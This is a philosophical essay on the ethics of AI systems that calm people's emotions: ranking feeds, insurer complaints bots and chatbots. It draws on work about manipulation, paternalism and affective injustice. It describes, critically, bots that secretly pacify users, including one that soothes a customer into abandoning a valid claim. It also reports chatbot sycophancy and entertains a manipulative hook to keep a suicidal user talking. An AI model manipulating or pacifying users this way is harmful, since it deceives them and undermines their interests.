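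Douglas is unsure whether to count knock-on effects, such as a passion for model trains that develops because the drug made you less gloomy. This uncertainty matters a lot for feeds because, if knock-on effects count, preventing a minute of anger could be a significant interference when that anger would have led someone to join a campaign.

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) starts from manipulation instead of mental integrity. He argues for a moral right against manipulation but is more cautious about a general legal right, which could easily be too vague or too broad. He suggests that lawmakers first ban the most egregious practices, especially those that amount to theft, such as hidden terms and automatic enrollment in programs that take people's money and time. The complaints bot fits this model well because the insurer keeps money it owes. Companion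 apps that delay a user's goodbye take her time. The calming feed takes neither money nor time, so its critics have to rely on the broader moral right.

### Does manipulation override anyone's authority?

In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, Sarah Buss argues that the wrong of manipulation has relatively little to do with autonomy, because a manipulator usually relies on her target to make a choice rather than taking the choice away. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless and some of it is valuable. Her best-known example is romantic love, where people who hope that someone will fall in love with them rarely rely on reasons alone.

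Whether manipulation leaves autonomy intact depends on what autonomy is. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes four kinds. A person has agential autonomy if her behavior is genuinely her own action, rational autonomy if she acts on what she believes are the weightiest reasons, moral autonomy if she follows her own moral convictions, and personal autonomy if her most cherished values determine what she does. The tenant's feed ranked her neighbors' angry posts about the rent increase too low for her to see, so she stayed home and missed their meeting. Staying home was her own action, and she had no reason to think she should be anywhere else. But if standing by her neighbors is among her most cherished values, the ranking kept her from living by it. Buss's point about choice is therefore compatible with a loss of personal autonomy.

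It also doesn't fully address the premise, which is about emotions. After drinking the coffee, you still have all the choices you had before, but your complaint was about the drug.

Buss's point about love is more damaging, because the premise would be false if it condemned every emotional influence that people don't notice. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophy paper about making people feel better against their wishes, offers a way to restrict the premise. It argues that soothing a friend or lighting candles for a spouse is fine because the friend or spouse is open to being moved in this way by the person doing it, who notices if that openness changes. Similarly, people who buy a ticket to a horror film have agreed to be frightened.

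The chatbot's user has shown this openness by asking for comfort. The insurer's customer has asked for her money, and the feed's users have asked only to see posts. The platform can't infer from this that they want it to make them calmer, and a ranker can't detect that someone would rather stay angry. Buss's objection doesn't defeat the premise if the premise covers only influence to which people are not open in this way. The premise then applies much more clearly to the feed and the complaints bot than to the chatbot.

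### If people end up better off

Welfarists, who think that only how well people's lives go matters morally, would reject the premise about benefits. In their view, people who are secretly calmed have no grounds for complaint if the calming leaves them better off overall.

Welfarists can still distrust manipulation. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein points out that manipulators override the choices of people who probably know most about their own lives, while the manipulators, as outsiders, are likely to lack critical information. On the welfarist view in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016), Jonathan Baron thinks manipulation is bad because its purpose is to prevent good reflection, or the choice such reflection would lead to. Under these accounts, most manipulation is wrong,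 but a manipulator who really did know better would have an excuse.

The evidence offers little support for defending the calming feed as good for its users, because months of altered feeds had no detectable effect on their well-being. The feeds did make users slightly less hostile to their political opponents, but this may benefit the opponents more than the users. A platform that cites this effect is claiming to protect others rather than the users themselves. Most people accept that more readily as a reason to interfere, but the platform then has to show that the hostility it prevents would have harmed someone.

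Influence can seem to wrong people even when it makes them feel better. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) retells a story by the philosopher John Rawls, who served in the Second World War. A Lutheran pastor told the troops that God aimed their bullets at the Japanese and protected them from Japanese bullets. Rawls was furious and upbraided the pastor for saying what he must have known was false. Sunstein thinks Rawls was angry because the pastor treated the soldiers with contempt by using religion in bad faith to make them feel better. A welfarist could reply that false confidence gets soldiers killed, but Rawls would surely have objected even if every soldier had come home.

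Sunstein is less certain about a case in his own family. When doctors found that his father had an incurable brain tumor, his mother told her husband that he was basically fine. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. His uncertainty makes sense if kindness can outweigh the reason not to deceive someone but doesn't remove that reason.

Welfarists could accept much of this by counting an insult to someone's dignity as a loss of welfare. *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein 2016) treats this as one of two options, the other being that dignity has value of its own. If being manipulated is itself bad for a person, a welfarist has to count that loss even when the person never finds out. The practical disagreement with the premise about benefits then mostly disappears, since both sides agree that there is something for the benefits to outweigh.

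At the opposite extreme from the welfarist, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* argues that a good feeling benefits a person only if she is willing to have it and to get it in that way. In the film *Amélie*, the heroine secretly convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. If the widow would have refused comfort of this kind, then on this view it does her no good. Benevolent manipulators would then usually have no benefit to offer as an excuse. But this seems too strong, because a sulking man whose sister makes him laugh against his will is probably better off.

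A comparison in the same paper is more convincing. If Frank steals a pair of earrings and gives them to Jane, he wrongs their owner, while Jane has just received a nice present. Unlike Jane, the widow could complain on her own behalf. So if benevolent manipulation is wrong, it wrongs the person it comforts and doesn't just break a general rule.

### Some order has to come first

A platform's designers might accept all this but argue that it doesn't apply to them, because a feed has to be in some order, every order affects how people feel, and they merely picked a gentler one.

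In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) defends nudges on similar grounds. To nudge people is to present a choice in a way that makes them more likely to choose well. The standard example is Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's Carolyn, a cafeteria manager like the one described earlier. She could put the healthiest food first, put the most profitable food first, or arrange everything at random. She might try to be neutral by helping people get what they would have chosen anyway, but there may be no such choice, since what they choose depends on the order. Lichtenberg concludes that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable, and it makes no sense to tell Carolyn that she ought not to do something she can't avoid.

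Feed designers are in much the same position. They can sort posts by predicted clicks, tone or time, or at random. Even showing the newest first, which looks neutral, favors people who post all day, and if those people are angry, users will see more anger. Nobody can work out what users would have felt without any ranking, because every feed has an order.

The inevitability defense excuses designers for having some effect on how people feel, but not for deciding to make people calmer. Passengers in the crowded subway car described earlier can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse shoving a rival off the train. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch make a similar objection to nudging, which Lichtenberg discusses. They argue that someone who shapes a choice on purpose imposes her will on another person, while an unplanned influence does not. Designers can't avoid affecting moods,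 but they can avoid aiming at a particular mood, for instance by sorting posts only by time.

Even so, the comparison with the shove is unfair to some designers. The passenger who shoves his rival harms him to gain an advantage. But if the train lurched and another passenger, bound to fall against someone, deliberately leaned toward a man in a thick coat and away from a child, nobody would blame him. A designer who learns that ranking by clicks makes people angrier, and switches to an order that doesn't, has acted much like him.

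A designer who uses the ranker to lower people's anger as far as possible is in a different position. Suppose 10% of the posts available to a user are angry, and ranking by clicks makes them 25% of what she sees. Bringing the share back to 10% mostly undoes the company's own influence, but cutting it to 1% is a new influence that the need to choose some order doesn't justify. Lichtenberg could reply that 10% isn't neutral either, since it depends on whom the user follows and which posts count as available. But designers don't need a perfectly neutral baseline to see the difference between no longer promoting angry posts and almost eliminating them.

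Lichtenberg's answers to Hausman and Welch also work better for cafeterias than for feeds. She thinks "imposition" exaggerates what nudges do, because it suggests that people can't escape them. A diner who wants fries can walk past the fruit, but a user can't easily look for posts she doesn't know about. Lichtenberg adds that the benefits of a nudge may outweigh the imposition, especially since snack companies will otherwise arrange things to suit themselves. A platform can't readily use this argument, because its own commercial interests would otherwise determine the order of posts.

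She also thinks some nudges need no excuse. In one government experiment, vendors reported the rebates they owed on a form with the signature box at the top instead of the bottom. In three months, companies using this form admitted to owing an extra $1.59 million, apparently because they had promised to be truthful before filling it in. It is hard to object to a form that makes people more honest. Calm is a more controversial goal, since people may have good reason for some of the anger that a feed prevents.

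Finally, a platform's operator might argue that it owns the feed. Douglas, in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, examines a similar defense using two imaginary prisons. One superintendent sprays a harmless drug into the corridors to reduce aggressive impulses, and another achieves the same effect by painting the walls a soothing green. Both announce what they are doing. Someone who objects only to the spray might say that a superintendent has the right to decide the color of her walls but not the chemistry of the prisoners' brains.

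Douglas doesn't think this explains the difference. If the spray is wrong because it enters people's bodies, the objection has nothing to do with their minds. If it is wrong because of what it does to their minds, that still needs explaining, and the explanation would apply to anyone who did the same thing, whatever they owned. By the same reasoning, owning a feed doesn't settle whether a company may use it to calm people. The feed also isn't much like the green walls, since prisoners can see the paint and it doesn't calm them by withholding information.

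### When someone may be about to die

Sometimes interfering with people for their own good seems clearly right. The most widely accepted defense is soft paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) explains with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back for long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he does and still wants to cross, even in order to die, she would let him go. A hard paternalist might go on holding him. (Lichtenberg uses "soft paternalism" for nudging, which is a different idea.)

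Suppose a man tells a chatbot late at night that he is about to kill himself. The chatbot can't tell whether he has thought this through or whether depression, alcohol or a terrible day has distorted his judgment. If it stops to ask whether he wants it to influence his feelings, it may lose the time in which someone could help him. The possible mistakes are also very unequal, because deferring to a man whose judgment is impaired may lead to his death, while delaying a man who has made a considered decision sets him back one night.

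The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism mentions another justification. People know they are prone to depression, so they would arguably all agree to short-term interventions to prevent suicide, in which others find out whether someone is depressed and try to treat the depression.

In this situation, the chatbot may influence the man's emotions in ways that would otherwise be objectionable. It can use a soothing tone to slow him down and keep him writing while it urges him to contact a crisis line or someone nearby. If nothing more honest would hold his attention, it might even hint that it has one more thing to tell him, as some companion apps do when users try to leave. But there is still some reason not to manipulate him, so a plain request to stay is better if it is likely to work as well. Once he is safe and with people who can assess him, the chatbot may not keep managing his mood in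 secret. Developers should also involve people in such emergencies, as the team that tested Therabot did.

Ordinary sadness doesn't justify any of this. A woman who is miserable after a breakup usually understands what has happened. Being sad for another day will do her no irreversible harm, and a chatbot has time to ask what kind of help she wants. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* allows secretly lifting someone's mood as a last resort, for example when depression has left them with hardly any interests. But depression often lasts for months, so outside a crisis there is usually time to offer help openly.

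Irritation is a harder case, because anger can impair judgment, and a message sent at midnight can end a friendship. But soft paternalism supports only a limited response. On Joel Feinberg's version, when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give him information or point out flaws in his reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice he then makes. A prompt to confirm that he wants to send the message would meet this standard. The calming feed wouldn't, because it acts before anger has impaired the user's judgment and never returns the decision to him.

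### When calm is also profitable

Paternalism in the strict sense requires acting only for the other person's good, and companies rarely do that. If advertisers pay more to appear beside cheerful posts, a platform that ranks angry posts lower both makes money and spares its users some anger. The encyclopedia's entry raises the possibility that "only" is too strict. Lichtenberg, citing Gerald Dworkin, suggests describing reasons, rather than policies, as paternalistic, which makes mixed motives easier to assess. The platform has a paternalistic reason and a commercial one, and only the first can support the defense that the platform acts for its users' good.

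A company can benefit people while profiting from them, just as a lifeguard who works for the wages still saves the swimmer. But the commercial motive matters because it helps to predict what the company will do when its users' interests and its own diverge. Suppose it has built two rankers. One lowers anger by five points out of 100 and reduces time on the platform by 3%. The other lowers anger by two points and increases time on the platform by 3%. If the company thinks that less anger is better for its users and still chooses the second ranker, their welfare doesn't explain the choice. Keeping a calming ranker that loses money, or dropping a profitable one that leaves people worse off, would be better evidence of benevolence.

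The insurer may also have mixed motives. Its managers may sincerely dislike seeing customers upset. But they could relieve this customer's distress by paying her claim, so concern for her feelings doesn't explain why they soothe her instead.

### Who decides which mood is good

Even a company with no commercial motive would have to decide how it wants people to feel. Mill thought that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Lichtenberg thinks he was too confident, because people deceive themselves, misjudge their circumstances and want incompatible things, such as cake today and good health in old age. Someone who opens a feed may likewise want both a peaceful evening and news of what the city council has just done. Lichtenberg thinks that when Carolyn can't ask everyone, she can reasonably assume that most of her customers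 want to live long and healthy lives.

Assuming that people want to be calm is less safe than assuming that they want to be healthy. Good health helps with almost any plan, but the most useful mood depends on what a person is trying to do. A nurse who is about to report dangerous conditions on her ward may need her anger to go through with it. A widower may not want anyone to lighten his grief, because it is part of his attachment to his wife. A platform's records show what these people click on, which is a poor guide to whether they would want to feel better.

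The distinction between weak and strong paternalism helps show how far a designer's knowledge can justify interference. A weak paternalist would interfere with people's mistakes about facts but not with their values, while a strong paternalist would interfere with both. For example, a weak paternalist would restrain a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous.

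A chatbot can calm a user by correcting only her factual beliefs. For example, it can tell a frightened user that one missed call from her boss probably doesn't mean she has lost her job, without suggesting that she cares too much about her work. The designers of a feed that lowers everyone's anger about politics can defend it this way only if that anger rests on factual mistakes. Otherwise they are judging how much anger politics deserves on behalf of people who would disagree widely about that.

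## Calming people who have reason to be angry

Designers who decide how much anger politics deserves are judging whether other people's anger is fitting, meaning that its object merits it. One premise of the argument against calming systems is that some of the emotions they remove were fitting. This is hard to deny, since some angry users of feeds and chatbots have certainly been wronged. It is less clear what a person loses when she stops being angry about a real wrong, or whether software can tell a real wrong from an imagined one.

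### What makes anger fit

In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) compares anger with disappointment. Being disappointed that a friend betrayed you means wishing she hadn't, whereas being angry implies that she shouldn't have. Anger presents its object as a moral violation, so it is fitting only if there was one. The angry person must also know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. Someone who gets angry at everything her brother does isn't fittingly angry about his lie, even if he did lie. A cook's lifelong fury at a guest who only pretended to like the meal isn't fitting either.

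None of these conditions concerns consequences. Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to get angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but saying so gives her another reason to be angry.

*Computer says "No"* (Curry and Cercas Curry, 2022) distinguishes four ways to criticize an emotion, and lack of fit is only one of them. A woman who is terrified of tsunamis because she thinks they cause genetic mutations has a fitting fear, since tsunamis are dangerous, but she bases it on bad evidence. Anger at a man with a gun may be fitting and well founded, yet showing it could get you killed. Pleasure in someone else's pain can be criticized morally because it treats the pain as funny. Pleasant emotions can fail in these ways too, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's math results but the boy cheated. Most soothing software responds to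 the fact that an emotion hurts, which is not one of the four criticisms.

### What a person loses with her anger

Emotions carry information. Curry and Cercas Curry give the example of grief, from which you can learn how much you valued something you had taken for granted. Your family may learn this too, and an outsider who sees how they treat you learns what kind of grief they accept. Emotions also move people to act. If your boss passes over the best candidate for being a woman, anger may get you to write a letter of complaint.

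Software could in principle do these jobs without the anger. A bot could report the fault to the insurer and file the customer's appeal while she relaxed. Srinivasan thinks anger would still have value. She describes a person who has all the right moral beliefs and does her duty, but feels nothing about injustice. In Srinivasan's view, this person has done nothing wrong, but it would be better if she could feel anger at the wrongs she knows about. Similarly, appreciating a painting's beauty has a value that merely knowing it is beautiful lacks. People who express anger also call on others to join them in condemning what happened.

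The comparison with beauty supports only a modest conclusion about any single case. Missing one sunset is a small loss, and so is missing an hour of anger at an insurer that pays anyway. Never getting to be angry about a wrong that has shaped one's life is a greater loss. For ordinary grievances, the case against calming people rests mainly on what they would have learned from their anger and done because of it.

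A related worry is that software might add feelings that people have no reason to have. In *AI and emotion*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) imagines a pill that gives you the warm glow of having done a good deed when you haven't done one. He thinks taking it is wrong even if you know the glow is fake, because that feeling matters too much morally to fake. He concludes that people shouldn't deliberately induce morally important emotions, in themselves or others, when those emotions don't fit the situation. A bot that left the customer grateful to an insurer that had cheated her would break this rule. A bot that only lowered her anger might not, because it would reduce a feeling without adding a false one.

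### An unfair choice

Srinivasan's main argument starts from a debate at the Cambridge Union in 1965. The writer James Baldwin argued that the American dream had been achieved at the expense of Black Americans. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, didn't dispute the history but asked what good it did to dwell on it, and warned that white people would answer Black anger with violence. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique, the argument that people shouldn't get angry because it will only make things worse for them.

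She grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often does make things worse. Her reply has four steps:

1. What was done to the victims of an injustice is itself a reason for them to be angry.
2. Their anger often brings dismissal or punishment, so they also have a reason of self-interest to give it up.
3. They therefore have to sacrifice either a fitting response to the wrong or a chance to improve their situation.
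4. Having to make this choice, through no fault of their own, is a further injustice on top of the original one.

Srinivasan calls this further wrong "affective injustice". It doesn't follow that victims should always choose anger. Baldwin himself spoke of having to control his rage so that it wouldn't destroy him. But people who recommend calm have to explain why victims' self-interest should outweigh their reason to be angry, and they tend to treat the punishment of anger as a fact of nature when it is something other people do.

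Stockdale (2024), in *(Why) Do We Need a Theory of Affective Injustice?*, objects to the last step. People choose between fitting and prudent emotions all the time. Envy of a friend's talent for sports may be fitting and still ruin the friendship, without anyone having been treated unjustly. She argues that if victims of oppression suffer an additional injustice, the conflict between fitting and prudent emotions can't be what makes it unjust.

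This seems right, but it does not rule out a narrower version of the argument. The injustice may lie in the second step, where other people penalize fitting anger. Srinivasan considers this version in a footnote and is open to it. This version also makes it clear who is at fault. An insurer that deals with polite complaints first and leaves angry ones for a week penalizes anger that its own mistake provoked, and a bot that asks for a calmer tone before it will continue enforces that penalty.

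In the interview *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), Srinivasan says that behaving angrily is part of being angry. She is answering a possible defence of Buckley, that Baldwin was free to feel angry as long as he didn't show it. Nonviolent movements do teach their members to stay outwardly calm, even under attack, but this takes long training and is much easier in a group, and a customer alone at her keyboard has neither the training nor the group.

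### Three ways to stop being angry

Archer and Mills ask what people would have to do to comply with a demand to let go of fitting anger. They examine the strategies in Gross's model of emotion regulation and find a drawback in each.

Suppression means hiding the anger, which leaves the feeling in place and uses up attention. In one experiment, people looked at slides of injured men while either hiding their feelings or reinterpreting what they saw, and those who hid their feelings remembered less afterwards. Archer and Mills also cite links between suppressed anger and heart disease, though suppression may not be the cause. People who suppress anger may also direct it at others who did not cause it. The poet Audre Lorde wrote that hers came out most readily against other Black women.

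Distraction works better. A woman who stops listening when her colleagues make sexist jokes will get angry less often, but she will also be slower to learn which of them she should avoid being alone with.

Reappraisal is the strategy chatbots are best at, and Archer and Mills accept that it reduces anger without the ill effects of suppression. But they worry about what the person ends up believing. If a woman who was harassed decides that it wasn't really harassment, she is calmer but mistaken. She could instead take a broader view while still believing she was harassed, but this may remind her of every similar incident and make her angrier. She could also look at the event as an outsider would, but then her complaint tends to change from "you wronged me" to "you have done wrong," which is a weaker thing to say to the man who harassed her.

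Victims therefore have to choose between bottling up their anger, which harms them, and calming down in ways that make the injustice harder to fight. Archer and Mills object to requiring people to manage their feelings for the comfort of others. They don't object to counting to ten before replying, which controls what a person says rather than what she feels, or to avoiding racists for one's own peace of mind.

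A chatbot can spare people much of the effort of calming their own anger. A woman who has been harassed by a man, for example, no longer has to search for a kinder interpretation of his behavior if a chatbot can offer her three in a few seconds. Getting them easily doesn't make any of them true, and she may examine them less carefully than ones she had struggled to find.

### Rival accounts of the injustice

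Other philosophers give different accounts of affective injustice, and *Fear and Affective Injustice*, a chapter by Archer and Mills, summarizes three of them. Shiloh Whitney identifies the wrong as a refusal of uptake, in which people treat a woman's anger as a symptom of her character and don't let it affect their view of what she is angry about. Alfred Archer and Benjamin Matheson describe it as emotional imperialism, in which a powerful group imposes its emotional norms on a weaker one. Their example is the pressure on British public figures to wear a poppy in honor of the armed forces. Francisco Gallegos argues that people suffer affective injustice when they lack emotional goods they are owed, chiefly well-being and emotions that fit the world.

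If a calming system succeeds, customers may never face Srinivasan's choice between anger and prudence, because their anger has already gone. Whitney's account still applies to such a customer. The bot tells her that her frustration makes sense, but her feelings don't affect the insurer's opinion of her claim, so she gets uptake only in words. Gallegos's account counts both for and against calming her, since the customer gains some well-being but loses a fitting emotion.

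The charge of emotional imperialism fits general-purpose chatbots better, because they give similar advice to people in very different positions. The sociologist Merete Monrad (2024) asked ChatGPT when anger is appropriate and how to handle it. ChatGPT recommended deep breathing, humor, exercise and calm private conversation. For anger at work, it advised users to be constructive, avoid venting to colleagues and keep their careers in mind. If the anger persisted, it suggested going to human resources, but it never mentioned workers' rights or unions. These answers are evidence of a bias to test for, but models have changed a good deal since then and current chatbots may respond differently. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) raises the same concern about emotion-recognition software, which some companies use to monitor customer service workers.

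### Do moral reasons come first?

Hildebrand and Jackson (2025), in *Reframing Affective Injustice*, doubt that fit is the right standard. They distinguish the feeling of anger that comes over a person, which they consider morally neutral, from anger that she acts on, which they consider acceptable if moral principles guide and limit it. A victim can therefore feel angry and still pursue justice sensibly, so Srinivasan's choice between the two is often avoidable. Moral rules are also easier to apply than a rule about proportion. A soldier who comes home from a terrible war and finds that his wife has been unfaithful may have good reason to be angry about both. The two angers merge, and nobody can say how much of the total is too much, but it is much clearer that he may not hit her.

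Hildebrand and Jackson add that anger is an unreliable guide. Psychologists have found that angry people blame others too readily, lean on stereotypes and resist evidence that would otherwise persuade them. Hildebrand and Jackson see less reason for anger when someone can achieve justice without it, and they think it is probably better on the whole to train anger away.

This is a serious objection to valuing fitting anger for its own sake, but it doesn't help the insurer. Hildebrand and Jackson think people are entitled to express anger within moral limits, and that others should hear a just claim however angrily someone makes it. They put moral reasons first, and those include the reason to pay people what they are owed. And if nobody can measure the right amount of anger, the designers of a calming system can't claim to be reducing anger to that amount.

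### The case for keeping emotion regulation out of chatbots

Curry and Cercas Curry draw the most sweeping conclusion about software, that emotion regulation has no place in conversational AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To soothe or strengthen someone's emotion responsibly, one has to judge whether the emotion is fitting, reasonable, prudent and morally acceptable.
2. Conversational AI can't make this judgment, because it doesn't understand emotions.
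3. Anyone who regulates another person's emotions should be answerable for the result, and a conversational system can't be.
4. So conversational AI shouldn't regulate people's emotions.

They support the first premise by describing what friends do. A good friend might encourage your anger if you rarely stand up for yourself, but discourage your pride if you tend to be arrogant, even when that pride is deserved. To do the same, a chatbot would need to know its user's character and decide which traits are desirable. The premise is plausible when the stakes are high but too demanding for small kindnesses, since people comfort crying strangers on trains without investigating first.

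The second premise was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. In *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 people described an emotional event from their lives, explained how they had seen it and rated it on 22 scales, such as how urgent it was and who was responsible. Five strangers read each of 500 stories and guessed the writer's ratings, and six language models did the same task. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had average errors of 0.357 and 0.365, compared with 0.389 for the human readers. They also identified the writers' negative emotions more accurately than the humans.

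Across the six models, performance was weakest on accountability, control and certainty. This matters because whether anger is justified depends largely on who was responsible and whether they could have acted otherwise. The test also scores how well a reader, human or model, reconstructs the writer's view of the event, not whether that view was correct. A model could get full marks on a jealous husband's story by predicting that he felt betrayed, even if his wife had done nothing wrong.

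Some evidence suggests that models can also consider whether a situation is just. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) reports that several models brought up systemic inequality without being asked. One criticized the advice to "stay calm and comply" with the police for ignoring race. But a chatbot that can assess a grievance won't necessarily do so. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) observes that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not it has any basis. Cheng and colleagues found models siding with people most human readers had judged to be in the wrong.

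Curry and Cercas Curry could answer that a system without feelings only imitates such judgments. But an insurance ombudsman, who settles disputes between insurers and customers, can use the policy, the claim and the relevant rules to find out whether a customer's anger is justified, without sharing that anger. A complaints bot that can read the file can be better placed to judge than a sympathetic friend who hears only one side. Curry and Cercas Curry also mention, without pursuing it, that AI might do better to aim for a detached "rational compassion" than to imitate human empathy. So the claim that a system "cannot judge" should probably be changed to "often does not judge," and the fault then lies with whoever set it up to soothe people without checking whether their anger is justified.

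The premise about answerability is true of the software but not of the company behind it. An insurer answers for what its call-center staff tell customers, and can answer for a bot in the same way. In practice, though, a customer who has been calmed may drop her complaint, and then she won't ask a manager or a court to look at how the bot treated her.

Curry and Cercas Curry also weaken their conclusion by conceding that validating a user's emotions may help in psychotherapy and education. People in therapy are often more vulnerable than people complaining about a bill, and misjudging their emotions can do more harm. If chatbots couldn't judge emotions and nobody could be held responsible for what they say, therapy would be one of the last places to let them validate a user's emotions.

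The exception for therapy makes sense if something else justifies the influence, such as the user's own wish for help with her feelings, along with supervision by clinicians. But then the exception has to extend beyond therapy, because someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for comfort has the same wish, though usually without the supervision. The argument then supports only a narrower rule, that a system shouldn't soothe people by default when it can't find out whether they have been wronged, or can but doesn't.

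### The complaints bot, worked twice

Suppose a pipe bursts in a woman's kitchen and does $4,000 of damage. Her policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, and a hurried claims handler records the burst as a slow leak and refuses the claim. She writes to the insurer in a fury, attaching the plumber's report.

In one version, the bot says it can see why she is angry and will check the decision. It compares the plumber's report with the refusal, finds the mismatch, and passes the case to an employee who can overturn the refusal. Within a week she gets her money and a message admitting the error. In the other, the bot says her frustration makes sense, explains that water damage is one of the hardest areas to assess, and thanks her for her patience. She feels that someone has listened, and stops pursuing the claim.

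A survey that evening might find her equally calm in both versions. In the first, she is calm because she has much less left to be angry about. Curry and Cercas Curry write that people should be free of negative emotions because nothing is wrong, "not because we have devised an emotional pacifier." In the second version, the wrong is as large as before, and she has lost her main motive for getting it put right. The insurer has also lost a warning that one of its handlers is misclassifying leaks.

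Even the helpful bot calmed her before it had fixed anything, while her anger was still fitting. But she lost very little, because her anger had already prompted a check of the decision, and she would have noticed if the money hadn't come. The insurer could avoid even this small loss by having the bot check the file first, which takes software seconds, and begin its reply with the result.

Payment alone may not be enough. Srinivasan points out that angry people often want the person who wronged them to recognize what he did, and $4,000 without explanation doesn't give them that. A chatbot's apology doesn't either, according to *Chatbot apologies*, because a system without beliefs or intentions can't have the moral relationship that a serious apology requires. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares users' preferences for rote, explanatory and empathic apologies from chatbots. The customer could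 receive any of these and still be owed $4,000. An admission from a named employee, sent with the corrected decision, would do more.

The insurer can find it hard to tell the two bots apart using its usual figures. Suppose 1,000 furious customers write in and 300 of them have valid claims worth $4,000 each. Without a bot, 200 of the 300 persist and get paid, but with the soothing bot only 80 do. The other 120 give up a total of $480,000, while satisfaction scores may rise and open complaints fall. The insurer would discover these losses only by sampling the dropped complaints and checking whether the refusals were correct.

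Some techniques for calming conversations could make the second version more likely. In *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) instructed models to discourage blame, attend to users' emotional experience and ask for clarification before giving advice. This consistently reduced escalation in simulated conversations, even with highly resistant users. Asking for clarification should help a bot discover what went wrong. Discouraging blame is riskier, since anger at a wrong is largely about who is to blame. A bot that follows this rule too strictly might say that the customer feels let down instead of acknowledging that the insurer made a mistake.

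### Outrage that nobody sees

Suppose someone writes a furious post about a hospital that turned away a dying man. The ranker that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X would normally have left the post in place, unless it also attacked the other political party in several of the ways the researchers had listed. One ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* lowered posts expressing moral outrage, and it would probably have moved this one down even if the outrage was justified.

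On Srinivasan's conditions, someone who has never heard of a wrong has no reason of her own to be angry about it. Such a feed therefore keeps its readers from acquiring a reason for anger, rather than taking fitting anger away from them. The effect is like that of the distraction Archer and Mills describe, except that the readers didn't choose to look away and can't tell what they missed.

The writer loses something different, because she has called on others to share her anger and hardly anyone has heard her. This is a failure of uptake on Whitney's account, even though no reader has refused her call.

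A platform could limit the damage by ranking an angry post lower only if a calmer one about the same event stays near the top. Readers would then still learn about the hospital, but they would hear less from the victims. People tend to write most angrily about what has happened to them or their families, so the calmer post will often come from someone the event didn't affect.

Platforms can also approach the writers openly. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots held 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments. Half of the conversations had at most three messages from each side. Some people tried to justify their comments, some mocked the bots, and some reflected on their behavior. The bots often suggested more productive ways to argue. Some people found this condescending, though many thanked the bots. Unlike a quiet change in ranking, a conversation lets the writer explain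 why she was angry and ignore the advice.

### When calming someone is reasonable

Anger at a real wrong can still be out of proportion. If the insurer's customer starts sending threats to the handler who misread her report, the bot has good reason to calm her, and the handler is entitled to protection. But the bot should try to reduce only the excess anger. It can tell her in the same message that the threats must stop and that her claim is valid. Srinivasan also says in the interview that some anger has a real cause but the wrong target, as when people in economic difficulty blame migrants. Calming them removes the hostility but not the difficulty, so it is better to help them find out what caused the difficulty.

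An AI system can validate anger without pacifying the person. Telling a customer "You're right, this refusal looks wrong, and here is how to appeal" validates her anger and shows her how to act on it. The risk of validation is agreeing too much. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades chatbots' replies on a five-level scale by the stance they take toward the user's perspective in a conflict. Such a scale is useful because a reply can err in either direction, by smoothing over a real wrong or by endorsing an imagined one.

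Even mistaken emotions deserve some care. In their chapter on fear, Archer and Mills argue that dismissing a groundless fear can wrong the person who feels it, because doing so can amount to dismissing her. She may also turn to people who will make the fear worse. A chatbot can take someone's distress seriously while doubting that she is in danger.

Finally, people often want relief. Someone who has been angry at her landlord for three weeks may want one quiet evening, and she is entitled to it. Srinivasan sees something wrong with urging victims to hold on to their anger, because it can show a lack of care for them and treat them as instruments of a cause. A chatbot that kept the tenant angry for the sake of justice would be using her in this way. A chatbot can instead help her sleep without persuading her that the landlord was right, and offer to draft a letter with her in the morning.

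## What changes when millions are influenced at once

A chatbot that helps one angry tenant sleep in this way doesn't wrong her, and if it does the same for a million tenants, perhaps it has merely done something innocent a million times. Scale adds a wrong of its own only if there is a wrong that occurs when one system influences many people but wouldn't occur if many separate people influenced them instead.

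To look for a wrong that comes from having a single system, we can compare a system with 100 million users to a million counselors with a hundred clients each, who together influence as many people. An objection that applies equally to the counselors may be a good one, but it doesn't depend on there being only one system.

### Small shifts and thresholds

The earlier calculation about the angriest 5% of users assumed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, but a shift a tenth of that size still matters among 100 million people. Suppose distress also follows a bell curve, and the most distressed 5% are past the point at which a doctor would offer treatment. That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If a system raises everyone's distress by 0.02 standard deviations, roughly 0.2% of people cross it (the curve's height there, about 0.103, times 0.02). Among 100 million people,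 that is about 200,000. If the system lowered distress by the same amount, about as many would drop back below the threshold.

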